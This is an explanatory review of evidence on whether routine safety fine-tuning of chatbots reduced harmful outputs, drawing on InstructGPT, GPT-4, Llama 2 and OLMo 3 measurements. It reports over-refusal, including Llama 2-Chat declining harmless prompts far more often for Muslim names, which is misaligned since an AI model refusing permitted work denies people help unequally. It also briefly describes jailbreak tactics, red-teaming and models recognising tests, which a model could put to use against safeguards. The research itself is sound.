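# Evidence that routine safety fine-tuning reduced real-world harms from deployed chatbots

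## What the claim is and how it could be shown

Safety fine-tuning is the part of a chatbot's training that teaches the language model to refuse or redirect harmful requests and to avoid abusive or dangerous answers. Nearly all developers of commercial chatbots now do it routinely, and they also filter the model's inputs and outputs and ban accounts that break the rules. People disagree about how much these routine steps protect anyone. Some critics argue that a precaution gives little protection if engineers repeat it without knowing why it works, because the failure that matters will be one they did not foresee. Defenders cite measurements showing that models with ordinary safety training give far fewer harmful answers than the same models without it. A stronger version of their claim is that fewer people come to harm as a result.

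### The security-mindset argument

The worry comes from computer security. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described it in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue between a security professional and a philanthropist. Ordinary paranoia there means imagining attacks and blocking each one. Security mindset, a phrase Yudkowsky borrowed from the security expert Bruce Schneier, also means guarding against mistakes in one's own assumptions.

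The main example is a file of users' passwords. A programmer with ordinary paranoia worries that an intruder will read the file, so they hide it in a protected part of the disk, or encrypt it and hide the key somewhere else. But the computer can still recover the passwords, and an intruder may find a way to make it do so. The deeper solution is to store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled value that lets the computer check a password without storing it. Keeping the file secret then matters much less. Using seven hidden keys instead of two is a poor substitute for hashing, because an intruder who can read the disk directly will probably get all of them.

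Yudkowsky also gives a numerical example of why good behaviour in normal use proves little about behaviour under attack. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has $2^{8000}$ possible inputs, or about $10^{2400}$. If $10^{100}$ of them make it misbehave, someone trying a billion random inputs a second would not find one before the end of the universe, but an adversary who understands the program can search for one. A designer therefore needs a "story" about why the system is safe, resting on as few assumptions as possible. The *security mindset* page on LessWrong, a web forum that also hosts Yudkowsky's dialogue, describes this as a positive argument in which each assumption is very certain and the conclusion is a meaningful guarantee. Making such an argument takes a different skill from finding flaws.

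The sequel, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, illustrates the point about routine with password rules. Many websites require capitals, lower-case letters and numbers. This rule accepts "Password1!" but rejects four ordinary words in a row, which would be much harder to guess. The security professional in the dialogue says whoever set it up was "blindly imitating impressive-looking mistakes they saw elsewhere", and customers and investors took the inconvenience as a sign of care.

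Yudkowsky wrote both dialogues about artificial general intelligence, five years before ChatGPT, so applying them to present-day chatbot safety training is an inference. The argument runs roughly as follows. Developers find prompts that produce bad answers, train the model against them, test again and release what passes. Each round addresses failures that somebody has already imagined or seen, which is ordinary paranoia. Nobody can give a short, solid account of why the model will refuse a dangerous request phrased in a way that was absent from its training. Once the procedure is an industry standard, companies follow it because other companies do, and it may go on reassuring people after it has lost any protective value it had.

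Yudkowsky's position leaves some room for routine safety measures. The security professional in the first MIRI dialogue says that shallow defences are "often good ideas too". In the sequel, the same character grants that a sensible programmer who looks up standard practice may do passably well on a very simple system, and that fixing bugs as they appear is reasonable for software that cannot destroy anything important. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, some in distress and some with bad intentions, hardly fits either description.

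The opposing claim is that ordinary safety training measurably reduced how often chatbots gave harmful answers, and with it the harm. This does not require a tuned chatbot to withstand a determined attacker. For a sense of scale, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, put a set of harmful requests to OLMo 3, a model whose developers published every stage of its training. Harmful answers fell from 39.0% before any tuning to 3.9% at the end of the standard sequence for a chat model. A model with a low average can still have a weakness that a skilled attacker will find, so the low average does not answer Yudkowsky, nor would a successful attack refute the claim about frequency.

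### Training and the safeguards around it

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the text in a very large collection of documents. Given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions, as a web page might. It has not been trained to act as an assistant, so its response to a harmful request depends on what kind of text tends to follow similar words in those documents.

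Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), continues the training on example requests paired with good answers. If some examples show a refusal of a dangerous request, the model learns to refuse as well as to help.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually comes next. *A Brief Explainer on the Simplest Form of AI Alignment* (2025) divides it into four steps. The tuned model writes pairs of answers to prompts chosen by the developer. Human annotators mark the answer they prefer, following the developer's criteria. A second model learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly. RLHF is also a safety measure when the criteria cover harm as well as helpfulness. Safety fine-tuning is therefore part of both RLHF and the step before it, and is seldom a separate stage.

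A safety classifier is a separate model, or a small detector attached to the chatbot's internal workings, that checks conversations and blocks the harmful ones. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a chatbot so that it answers a request it was trained to refuse, for instance by presenting the request as a scene in a novel. If a jailbreak works on the chatbot, a classifier may still block the answer.

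The evidence often mixes these protections, although they work in different places. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, distinguishes a model from a system, which is one or more models together with the other components of a working product. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so its effects remain wherever the model is run, unless somebody trains them away. Classifiers and account bans are part of the system and work only where the company runs it.

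A test of an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, can measure the effect of training alone. Figures from a hosted product such as ChatGPT reflect the combined effects of training, classifiers, bans and the company's standing instructions to the model, so outsiders cannot tell which of them caused a fall in harmful answers after an update. Counts of banned accounts are the weakest evidence about fine-tuning, since a company bans an account because a classifier or an investigator noticed it, regardless of how the model answered. Laboratory tests, often on small open models, therefore provide the cleanest evidence about fine-tuning, but data from hosted products is closer to real use.

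### Four kinds of evidence

The measurement furthest from harm is the unsafe rate on test prompts: the share of a model's answers that a stated judge, usually another AI model, finds harmful on a stated set of requests. With $n$ prompts and $K$ answers to each, Latif and colleagues write it as

$$U = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} h(x_i, y_{ik}),$$

where $h$ is 1 if answer $y_{ik}$ gives substantive help with the harmful request $x_i$, and 0 otherwise. Even this simple average leaves choices open. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and a model can give harmful help there and then refuse in its final answer, so Latif and colleagues report the two separately. A model that refused everything would also score a perfect zero. For that reason a low unsafe rate means more alongside a measure of over-refusal, the habit of declining harmless requests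 because they resemble harmful ones.

With test prompts, researchers can put the same requests to two versions of a model, use the same judge for both, and trace the difference to whatever changed between the versions. The rate of unsafe answers means little by itself because it depends on the scoring method. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) collected answers from 13 open models to five well-known test sets and scored each set's answers by its own method and by those of the other four. The same answers to one set, ForbiddenQuestions, were rated 97% unsafe by its own scorer, which counts almost any answer as unsafe, and about 12% unsafe by a scorer that looks for specific harmful detail.

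Rankings were more stable, at least at the extremes. With the ForbiddenQuestions scorer excluded, Google's Gemma 2 stayed among the three safest models in every condition, and two models whose makers had removed the refusal behaviour stayed among the four least safe. One model in the middle ranged over nine places. Test prompts are therefore reasonably good at detecting a large gap, such as the one between tuned and untuned models, but poor for choosing between two tuned models. Their reliability also depends on the type of harm. The test sets agreed closely about which models were worse on fraud (an average rank correlation of 0.84), but only weakly on hate and harassment (0.39) and hardly at all on privacy (0.29). *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that the harm in hate and harassment depends on who is speaking and to whom. Some older sets have also become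 too easy. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) gives mean pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94 on three of them, with almost every model passing almost every item.

Real conversations with a deployed chatbot show how often users actually get bad answers. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, using automated graders to look for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. It also checked how well OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts drawn from real conversations that had gone wrong, had predicted changes between releases. When the rate of some kind of disallowed content in real use rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the difficult prompts predicted the direction 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Re-running a representative sample of past conversations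 through the new model predicted it 92% of the time. A better score on difficult prompts is therefore weak evidence of better behaviour in use, at least for the modest changes between one release and the next.

Part of the trouble may be that tests are easy to distinguish from real conversations. In a study by Williams and colleagues, a detector built on GPT-5.2 recognised 98.9% to 100% of test runs and wrongly flagged 5.38% of real conversations as tests. Those tests covered scheming, coding and mathematics, so the result bears only indirectly on refusals. A model that can recognise a test also does not necessarily behave differently in it.

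Production rates also have gaps. OpenAI's sample left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attachments and users who had not let the company train on their data. People trying to hide misuse might well be in one of those groups. The graders make mistakes, and a sample of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million. Also, only the developer holds the logs. When Williams and colleagues used a public collection of older chats instead, their estimates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 with recent private data.

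Counts of misuse attempts that a company refused or stopped come closer to measuring harm, since a real person apparently meant to use the answer. They can show that safeguards sometimes stopped real adversaries, but not what share of attempts the safeguards caught, because nobody counts the ones that went unnoticed. A rise in bans may mean better detection or more criminals. The counts also don't show what the person did next. If a refused user got the same help from another model or a search engine, which researchers call displacement, the refusal prevented nothing. Companies also choose which cases to publish, and outsiders have little other evidence. Bengio and colleagues, for example, cite AI companies' own security analyses as evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in cyberattacks.

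The dispute is ultimately about injury and loss, such as savings lost to fraud, a suicide, or an intimate image made and spread without consent. Bengio and colleagues consider harms from AI-generated content in scams, blackmail and intimate imagery well documented, but write that "systematic data on their prevalence and severity remains limited". Without such data, researchers cannot compare trends in these harms with the spread of safety training. Individual cases can show that a safeguard failed and that the failure mattered, but they do not establish a rate, and a harm that a refusal prevented leaves no incident report. Uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without an AI model, fill part of the gap, but they measure what people could do rather than whether anyone was hurt.

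### Compared with what

How much training reduced harm depends on what the trained model is compared with. Comparing a tuned model with its base model captures the whole effect of tuning, and the difference is usually large enough to remain when a different judge scores the answers. But hardly any company would offer a base model to the public as a chatbot, so the comparison does not describe a choice that developers face. Some training can also evidently make a model less safe than its base model. Latif and colleagues found that one variant of OLMo 3, trained directly from the base model by reinforcement learning, gave harmful answers to 55.7% of requests, compared with 39.0% for the base model on the same requests. A better baseline would be a model with all the training for usefulness and none of the training for safety, but developers seldom release one.

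Comparing a release with the previous one shows whether the latest round of safety work helped, but the differences are small and the noise is considerable. Williams and colleagues found that the typical misbehaviour rate varied more during the life of a single release than between releases, perhaps partly because OpenAI changed its standing instructions to the model during that time. Only the larger changes between releases stood out. The previous release had also been through safety training, so one would expect equal rates if the training worked both times.

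A competitor's chatbot with weaker safeguards comes closest to showing what would have happened without stronger ones, because it is a real product with real users. But the two chatbots also differ in other ways, including who uses them, what features they offer and how hard journalists and regulators look for failures. Users whom the more careful chatbot refuses can also switch to the competitor's. A laxer competitor increases the contrast between the two chatbots, but it may also mean that the careful chatbot's refusals prevent less harm.

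## InstructGPT and Llama 2: the first comparisons with untuned models

OpenAI in 2022 and Meta in 2023 published early comparisons between tuned models and their base models. Developers have since replaced those models, and the measurements on OLMo 3 are a better guide to present practice. But the training methods became standard in the industry, and the early figures show how much a result could depend on the prompts.

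### InstructGPT

GPT-3 was a base model that OpenAI sold to businesses and programmers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned it into InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors.

The contractors first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, many of which came from OpenAI's customers. OpenAI then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these answers to produce a supervised model.

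Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. From the rankings, a separate reward model learned to score answers, so that the gap between two scores predicts which one a person would prefer:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are two answers, $r_\theta$ is the reward model's score, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half.

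In the last stage, reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts adjusted the supervised model to maximise

$$E_{(x,y)\sim D_{\pi_\phi^{\mathrm{RL}}}}\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, E_{x\sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\left[\log \pi_\phi^{\mathrm{RL}}(x)\right].$$

$E$ is an average, taken in the first term over prompts and the model's own answers. $\pi_\phi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\phi$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability for the supervised model. Their ratio grows as the new model drifts from the supervised one. The penalty based on this ratio, with a weight $\beta$ of 0.02, discourages the model from finding odd answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly. The final term rewards the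 model for still predicting ordinary text from GPT-3's original training data, $D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}$. OpenAI added this term, with a weight $\gamma$ of 27.8, because without it the model had become worse at some standard language tests.

Because this objective does not refer to harm, harm could affect training only through the answers that contractors wrote and ranked. OpenAI told the contractors to put helpfulness first when a customer's request was potentially harmful, so InstructGPT had little training in refusing requests.

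The reinforcement learning for InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3, and contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. Fortune (2022) reported that OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for all its customers after finding it much less likely to produce inappropriate answers.

The safety results were more modest. Ouyang and colleagues reported about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language. They used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings for a model to continue, and scored the continuations with an automatic toxicity detector. The longer preprint of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives average scores for the largest models under three instructions, with higher scores meaning more toxic text:

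| Instruction in the prompt | GPT-3 | Supervised tuning only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

Without the respectful instruction, InstructGPT's advantage over GPT-3 disappeared. When the prompt asked for offensive language, InstructGPT's average score was 40% higher than GPT-3's, because training had made it better at following instructions, including harmful ones. The supervised model did about as well as InstructGPT in the first row and better in the other two, but its continuations fitted the openings less well and raters liked them least, possibly because many were very short or garbled.

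The figures for made-up information are stronger evidence, partly because they come from customers' prompts. On closed-domain tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT models made something up in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Much of this reduction seems to come from the supervised tuning on demonstrations. OpenAI's January 2022 announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, gives slightly different rates of 41.4% for GPT-3 and 17.2% for InstructGPT, but only 7.8% for the model with supervised tuning alone.

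InstructGPT was no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias, Winogender and CrowS-Pairs. These tests use pairs of sentences that differ in a detail such as "he" or "she". A model with no preference gives both sentences the same probability, which produces the maximum entropy, or uncertainty, of 1 bit. The largest GPT-3 and InstructGPT models scored 0.735 and 0.737 respectively on Winogender, and 0.410 and 0.413 on CrowS-Pairs. When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT had lower entropy than GPT-3 on both tests, which counts as more bias. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that instructed models become more certain of their answers, whether or not the answers contain stereotypes.

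Contractors also checked answers to customers' prompts for sexual or violent content, harmful advice and contempt for protected groups. Such answers were too rare to reveal a significant difference between the models, so this early comparison provided little evidence that tuning reduced harm in ordinary use. OpenAI had abandoned an earlier label, "potentially harmful", because it required too much guessing about how people would use an answer.

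One example in the preprint, chosen to illustrate the problem, shows how tuning could make a model's output more harmful. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 continued with a list of other questions, such as how to get out of paying for a car, while InstructGPT gave a paragraph of practical tips. GPT-3's output was harmless only because it failed to process the prompt as a request for an answer.

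### GPT-4 and trained refusals

OpenAI trained refusals more directly for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), models after ordinary RLHF still sometimes gave advice on committing crimes and sometimes refused innocent requests, partly because its instructions to contractors had been too vague. OpenAI therefore added rule-based reward models, which were copies of GPT-4 that used written rules to classify each answer, for example as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, disallowed content or a safe answer. During reinforcement learning, the model earned extra reward for refusing harmful requests and for answering requests known to be safe. An early version refused to tell a user where to find cheap cigarettes, while a later one advised against smoking and then suggested some places to look.

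OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content, and that it followed company policy 29% more often on sensitive subjects such as medical advice and self-harm. On RealToxicityPrompts, it produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. *DecodingTrust* (2023), an outside evaluation that used the same collection of prompts, also reported low toxicity in both models and occasional refusals to continue a toxic opening.

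GPT-3.5 had already been through instruction tuning and RLHF, so these figures compare one tuned release with another. GPT-4 was also a more capable model, which may account for some of the improvement. The percentages aren't comparable with InstructGPT's scores, because OpenAI deliberately tested InstructGPT on a larger share of toxic prompts and reported an average score instead of a rate.

The report also acknowledges that jailbreaks still worked and that OpenAI needed to monitor for abuse in addition to training the model. It describes a less obvious drawback of the training. GPT-4's confidence in its answers to a multiple-choice exam closely matched how often it was right before tuning, but the match was much worse afterwards.

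### Llama 2-Chat

Meta published Llama 2 in July 2023 as both a base model and a tuned version, Llama 2-Chat, so outsiders could test them side by side. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes safety training with its own data and reward model. Annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers, combining a risk such as self-harm or theft with a tactic such as role play or misspelling. They also wrote safe answers for the model to imitate. After a few thousand examples, the model's safe answers were often more detailed than the annotators' own, and Meta switched to RLHF.

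The safety reward model learned from annotators' choices of the safest answer to each dangerous prompt, while another reward model scored helpfulness. The two goals can conflict, because a well-written scam email is helpful to the person who asked for it. An early version of Llama 2-Chat wrote an email asking for $10,000 under false pretences, and the version after safety RLHF refused.

Meta then used safety context distillation. It placed a sentence such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before a dangerous prompt, which usually led the model to give a safer answer. It then trained the model to give that answer to the same prompt without the added sentence. The technique sometimes turned a good answer into a vague one, so Meta kept the new answer only if the safety reward model scored it above the original. Meta also left out harmless prompts, because including them led to more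 needless refusals.

The main result for Llama 2 came from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups. An automatic classifier judged 24.60% of the 70-billion-parameter base model's outputs toxic, compared with 0.01% for the tuned version. In the other three model sizes, the toxic share also fell from more than 20% to 0.02% or less. The gap is partly due to Meta's decision not to filter toxic text aggressively out of the original training data, which left more for the tuning to correct.

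Two rival models with 7 billion parameters improved much less after instruction tuning. Falcon's rate fell from 14.53% to 7.89%, and MPT's from 22.32% to 16.33%. This suggests that instruction tuning accounts for only some of Llama 2's improvement, though the three models also differed in other ways.

A more controlled experiment by Touvron and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained six versions of the model on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, but varied the safety data from none to all of roughly 100,000 examples. As the share of safety data rose, average safety scores improved, the worst answers gradually disappeared, and average helpfulness stayed about the same. The version with no safety data is close to the ideal baseline, and developers seldom release such a version. However, Meta's own reward models did the scoring, and a model may learn to score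 well with such models without becoming equally safe by other standards.

Meta gave its tuned models about 2,000 adversarial prompts and had three people judge each answer. The raters found safety violations in about 4% of the 34-billion-parameter model's answers, while a classifier rated only 0.02% of its answers on ToxiGen as toxic. The two tests measured different things, since a polite answer can still contain dangerous advice.

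Meta also had more than 350 people attack the models and used their findings in further training. Over several rounds, the average number of prompts that drew a bad answer from the smallest model fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour. An attacker needed about four times as long, on average, but could still succeed within a few hours.

Safety tuning seemed to cause little over-refusal on ordinary prompts. Llama 2-Chat wrongly refused about 0.05% of them in Meta's helpfulness tests. It refused a far higher share of 210 harmless prompts that Meta had written to look dangerous, such as one asking for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet.

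### Smaller gaps on other prompts

Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, gave several small open models the same 2,400 prompts. They drew 1,000 at random from RealToxicityPrompts, 1,000 from its most toxic openings, and 400 from another collection about race, gender, age and religion. They used an automatic classifier to rate the first 50 tokens, or word fragments, of each answer for toxicity. They then tuned each chat model further on Dolly, a public set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers with no intentionally toxic content.

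| Model | Base | Tuned by developer | After further tuning on Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |

Developers' tuning reduced toxicity in all four models, but the reduction ranged from about a third for Llama 2 to about nine-tenths for Gemma 2. (Hawkins worked at Google DeepMind during the study, and Google makes Gemma.) The same Llama 2 model's toxicity rate had fallen from 21.25% to zero on ToxiGen, but on the random openings it rose slightly after tuning, from 2.2% to 2.8%. The near-total success that Meta reported therefore depended partly on ToxiGen and its classifier.

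The last column shows the results after further training on harmless data. This training undid most of the improvement in Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, and left the older Gemma more toxic than its base model. Llama 2 hardly changed, but it had gained least from the developer's tuning. A business that adapts an open-weight chat model to its own needs can unintentionally remove the protection, so the developer's published figures may not apply to the chatbot its customers use.

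### Unequal refusals

The drawbacks of safety training can also affect some people more than others. In *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms*, Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues (2024) turned the stereotypes behind ToxiGen's hateful statements into harmless sentences for a model to complete, such as one about a person getting into a plane. They varied only the person's name, using names associated with different ethnic and religious groups. They ran the resulting 1,792 prompts three times on each of four models and classified all 21,504 answers by hand.

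On a set of harmless prompts, harmful answers fell from 6% for Llama 1, an earlier Meta model with less safety work, to almost none for Llama 2-Chat. But the largest Llama 2-Chat model refused 35% of the prompts. For another 9%, it gave what Chehbouni and colleagues call a harmful refusal, one whose explanation implies a stereotype. For example, when asked to complete a sentence about Mohammed signing up his children for an activity, the model declined to suggest anything that might promote violence, but it suggested an art class when the name was John.

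Non-harmful refusals reached 40% for Muslim names and 26% for White American names. The gap was wider in the 13-billion-parameter model, at 27% versus 4%. These rates come from prompts built around stereotypes. Meta's figure of 0.05% for ordinary prompts suggests they would be much lower in everyday conversation. The inequality is still a drawback of the safeguard. Chehbouni and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a financial chatbot that refuses to deal with a client called Mohammed.

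They suspect that Llama 2-Chat had adapted too closely to the tests that Meta used. The smaller improvement that Hawkins and colleagues found on other prompts fits this explanation, but differences between the prompts and classifiers could also explain it. It is clearer that this kind of scoring can miss harms. When Chehbouni and colleagues ran the type of toxicity classifier that Meta had used over their own collection of answers, it rated every one non-toxic. Harmful refusals therefore counted as successes because they were polite.

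## OLMo 3: harmful answers measured at every stage of training

OpenAI and Meta compared base models with finished chat models but kept most of their training data private. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research organisation in Seattle, built the OLMo 3 family of language models. Ai2 released the training data, the code and a saved copy of the model, or checkpoint, from every stage of training. Outsiders can therefore put the same harmful requests to successive checkpoints and look up what the model learned from in between.

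Latif and colleagues did this with the 7-billion-parameter version. A model that small is much weaker than the leading commercial chatbots, but Ai2 trained it with the usual steps in the usual order.

### The recipe

Ai2 first trained the base model to predict about six trillion tokens of text. Towards the end of this training, it added some instructions and written-out reasoning to the text to prepare the model for tuning, so even the base model had been trained on a little assistant-like text.

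It then tuned the model into two main versions. OLMo 3 Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, and OLMo 3 Instruct answers directly. Both went through supervised tuning, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), then reinforcement learning.

Like RLHF, DPO uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, but it needs no separate reward model. In its standard form it minimises the average over all pairs of

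$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right).$$

Here $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the chosen and rejected answers to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same probability before DPO began, and $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. The model improves its score by making chosen answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. Whether this also makes the model safer depends on how the developer picks the chosen answer. Ai2 mostly picked by model ability, taking the chosen answer from a large Qwen 3 model, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and the rejected answer from a very small one.

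The reinforcement learning mostly rewarded answers that a program can check, such as a correct solution to a maths problem or code that passes its tests. For general chat, another language model scored the quality of each answer.

Ai2 also made five experimental versions, called RL-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. These versions skipped supervised tuning and DPO, so they were not trained on the safety examples in those stages.

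### Safety examples and tests

The safety examples came from three public collections. CoCoNot covers requests that a chatbot should decline for various reasons, including danger. WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak contain harmful requests, some of them in the form of jailbreaks, along with harmless requests that resemble them. Adding up the figures that Ettinger and colleagues give for each collection shows how small a part they played in the 7-billion-parameter models:

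| Stage | Safety prompts, Think | Safety prompts, Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning | 89,642 of 2.27 million (4.0%) | 110,295 of 2.15 million (5.1%) |
| DPO | 11,881 of 200,000 (5.9%) | 26,671 of 259,922 (10.3%) |
| Reinforcement learning | No separate safety category | No separate safety category |

For the supervised stage of Think, Ai2 reused safety prompts from its earlier Tülu 3 recipe and had another model, DeepSeek R1, write the answers. Ai2 added these examples to a training mix aimed mainly at mathematics, coding and following instructions, so OLMo 3 is a fair test of routine safety tuning.

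The safety examples may have weakened some of the model's other abilities. In trials on an older model, Ai2 added up to 100,000 safety examples to a basic mix of 100,000 others. The average score on tests of ability rose from 39.2 to 40.9 for a model that reasons first, but fell from 29.0 to 27.0 for one that answers directly. The largest fall was in coding, from 23.2 to 14.0. Safety examples made up a much larger share of these trial mixes than of the final data.

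During development, Ai2 checked safety with six sets of prompts, which included plain harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless requests that look dangerous. It kept four more sets for the end. On the six development sets, where 100 is a perfect score, the finished Instruct model averaged 87.6 and the Think model 70.7. The gap was much wider on harmful requests placed inside one well-known type of jailbreak, which Instruct refused 75.2% of the time and Think only 23.4%. Ai2 reported these scores only for tuned models, so they don't show how much the tuning helped.

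### The audit

Latif and colleagues tested 12 checkpoints, including the base model, on two sets of harmful requests in English. SORRY-Bench has ten requests in each of 44 categories, though a loading error left out four of the 440. AILuminate, from the industry group MLCommons, supplied 1,200 more. Each checkpoint gave one answer per request, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the answer gave substantive help. For SORRY-Bench, the researchers also used the benchmark's own judge, a small model trained on 2,640 human-labelled answers.

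| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench, Claude judge | AILuminate, Claude judge | SORRY-Bench, own judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% | 55.4% |
| Instruct, supervised tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% | 14.2% |
| Instruct, DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% | 24.9% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% | 24.1% |
| Think, supervised tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% | 34.9% |
| Think, DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% | 46.3% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% | 34.6% |
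| RL-Zero, mathematics | 35.1% | 39.2% | 44.1% |
| RL-Zero, coding | 25.7% | 32.8% | 47.3% |
| RL-Zero, exact instructions | 10.3% | 13.9% | 18.1% |
| RL-Zero, general chat | 55.7% | 59.3% | 89.0% |
| RL-Zero, all four combined | 20.2% | 25.8% | 37.2% |

By the Claude judge's count, the full Instruct recipe reduced harmful answers by 90% on SORRY-Bench, from about 170 out of 436 to about 17, and by 72% on AILuminate. The reductions for Think were 81% and 57%.

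Supervised tuning produced most of the reduction in harmful answers. In the Think model, it accounted for 30.1 of the 31.4 percentage points by which the rate fell on SORRY-Bench. In the other three comparisons, the rate was lower right after supervised tuning than at the end of training. The difference for Instruct on SORRY-Bench is only about four answers and could easily be chance, but on AILuminate the number of harmful answers roughly doubled, from about 58 to 118.

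DPO raised the rate of harmful answers in both models on both sets of requests. This may be because Ai2 usually treated the larger Qwen model's answer as the better one when it chose the preference pairs, even for safety prompts. With its reasoning mode off, that model averaged 81.6 on Ai2's safety tests, below the 89.5 that OLMo 3 Instruct averaged after supervised tuning. DPO may therefore have taught OLMo 3 to imitate a more able but less cautious model. Neither Ai2 nor Latif and colleagues tested this explanation.

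Another possibility is that supervised tuning had made the model too cautious. On harmless prompts written to resemble jailbreaks, Instruct complied 88.1% of the time after supervised tuning, 96.4% after DPO and 98.0% at the end. Its refusal rate on harmful jailbreaks in the same collection fell from 80.9% to 72.5% and then 69.1%. The later stages reduced over-refusal but also made the model easier to misuse, and a count of harmful answers measures only the second change.

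The version trained with reinforcement learning on general chat, without any safety tuning first, gave harmful answers most often. Its rate was higher than the base model's on both sets of requests. Its reward came from a language model that scored the quality of answers, which probably encouraged full answers to every request. InstructGPT had shown a similar tendency when users asked it for offensive text. General helpfulness training therefore cannot explain the finished models' low rates of harmful answers.

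It is unclear why the rate of harmful answers fell to 10.3% in the version trained to follow exact instructions, which had no safety tuning. It was rewarded only for meeting requirements such as a set length or format. The model may have learned to meet them with answers that contained little useful content, which the judge would count as safe.

Latif and colleagues put the same requests to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. The Claude judge marked 3.4% to 5.5% of their SORRY-Bench answers as harmful, about the same as for OLMo 3 Instruct, and 2.5% to 4.3% of their AILuminate answers, less than half OLMo's rate. These figures reflect the companies' filters as well as the models' training. About a fifth of GPT-5.5's replies were blocked or empty, and the audit counted them as safe.

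### Limits of the comparison

The base model received each request as plain text to continue, while the tuned models received it in a chat format, which may explain some of the difference between them. A base model is scored as safe when it doesn't treat the prompt as a request, as when GPT-3 responded to the shoplifting question with more questions, so the audit would understate the benefit of tuning in such cases. But a chat format might have made the base model more cautious, because it would resemble the assistant conversations in its training text.

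The maximum answer length also differed: 1,024 tokens for Instruct, 4,096 for RL-Zero and 12,000 for Think. Longer answers have more room for harmful detail. But the judge read only the first 4,000 and last 2,000 characters of a long text, so it could have missed harmful content in the middle.

A more basic problem is that Ai2 did not release a version with all the supervised tuning except the safety examples. Those made up only 4% or 5% of more than two million examples, and their effect on the fall in harmful answers after supervised tuning can't be separated from that of the rest. Meta's experiment with varying amounts of safety data for Llama 2 is better evidence that safety examples have an effect of their own, although it lacked the outside judges used in the OLMo 3 audit.

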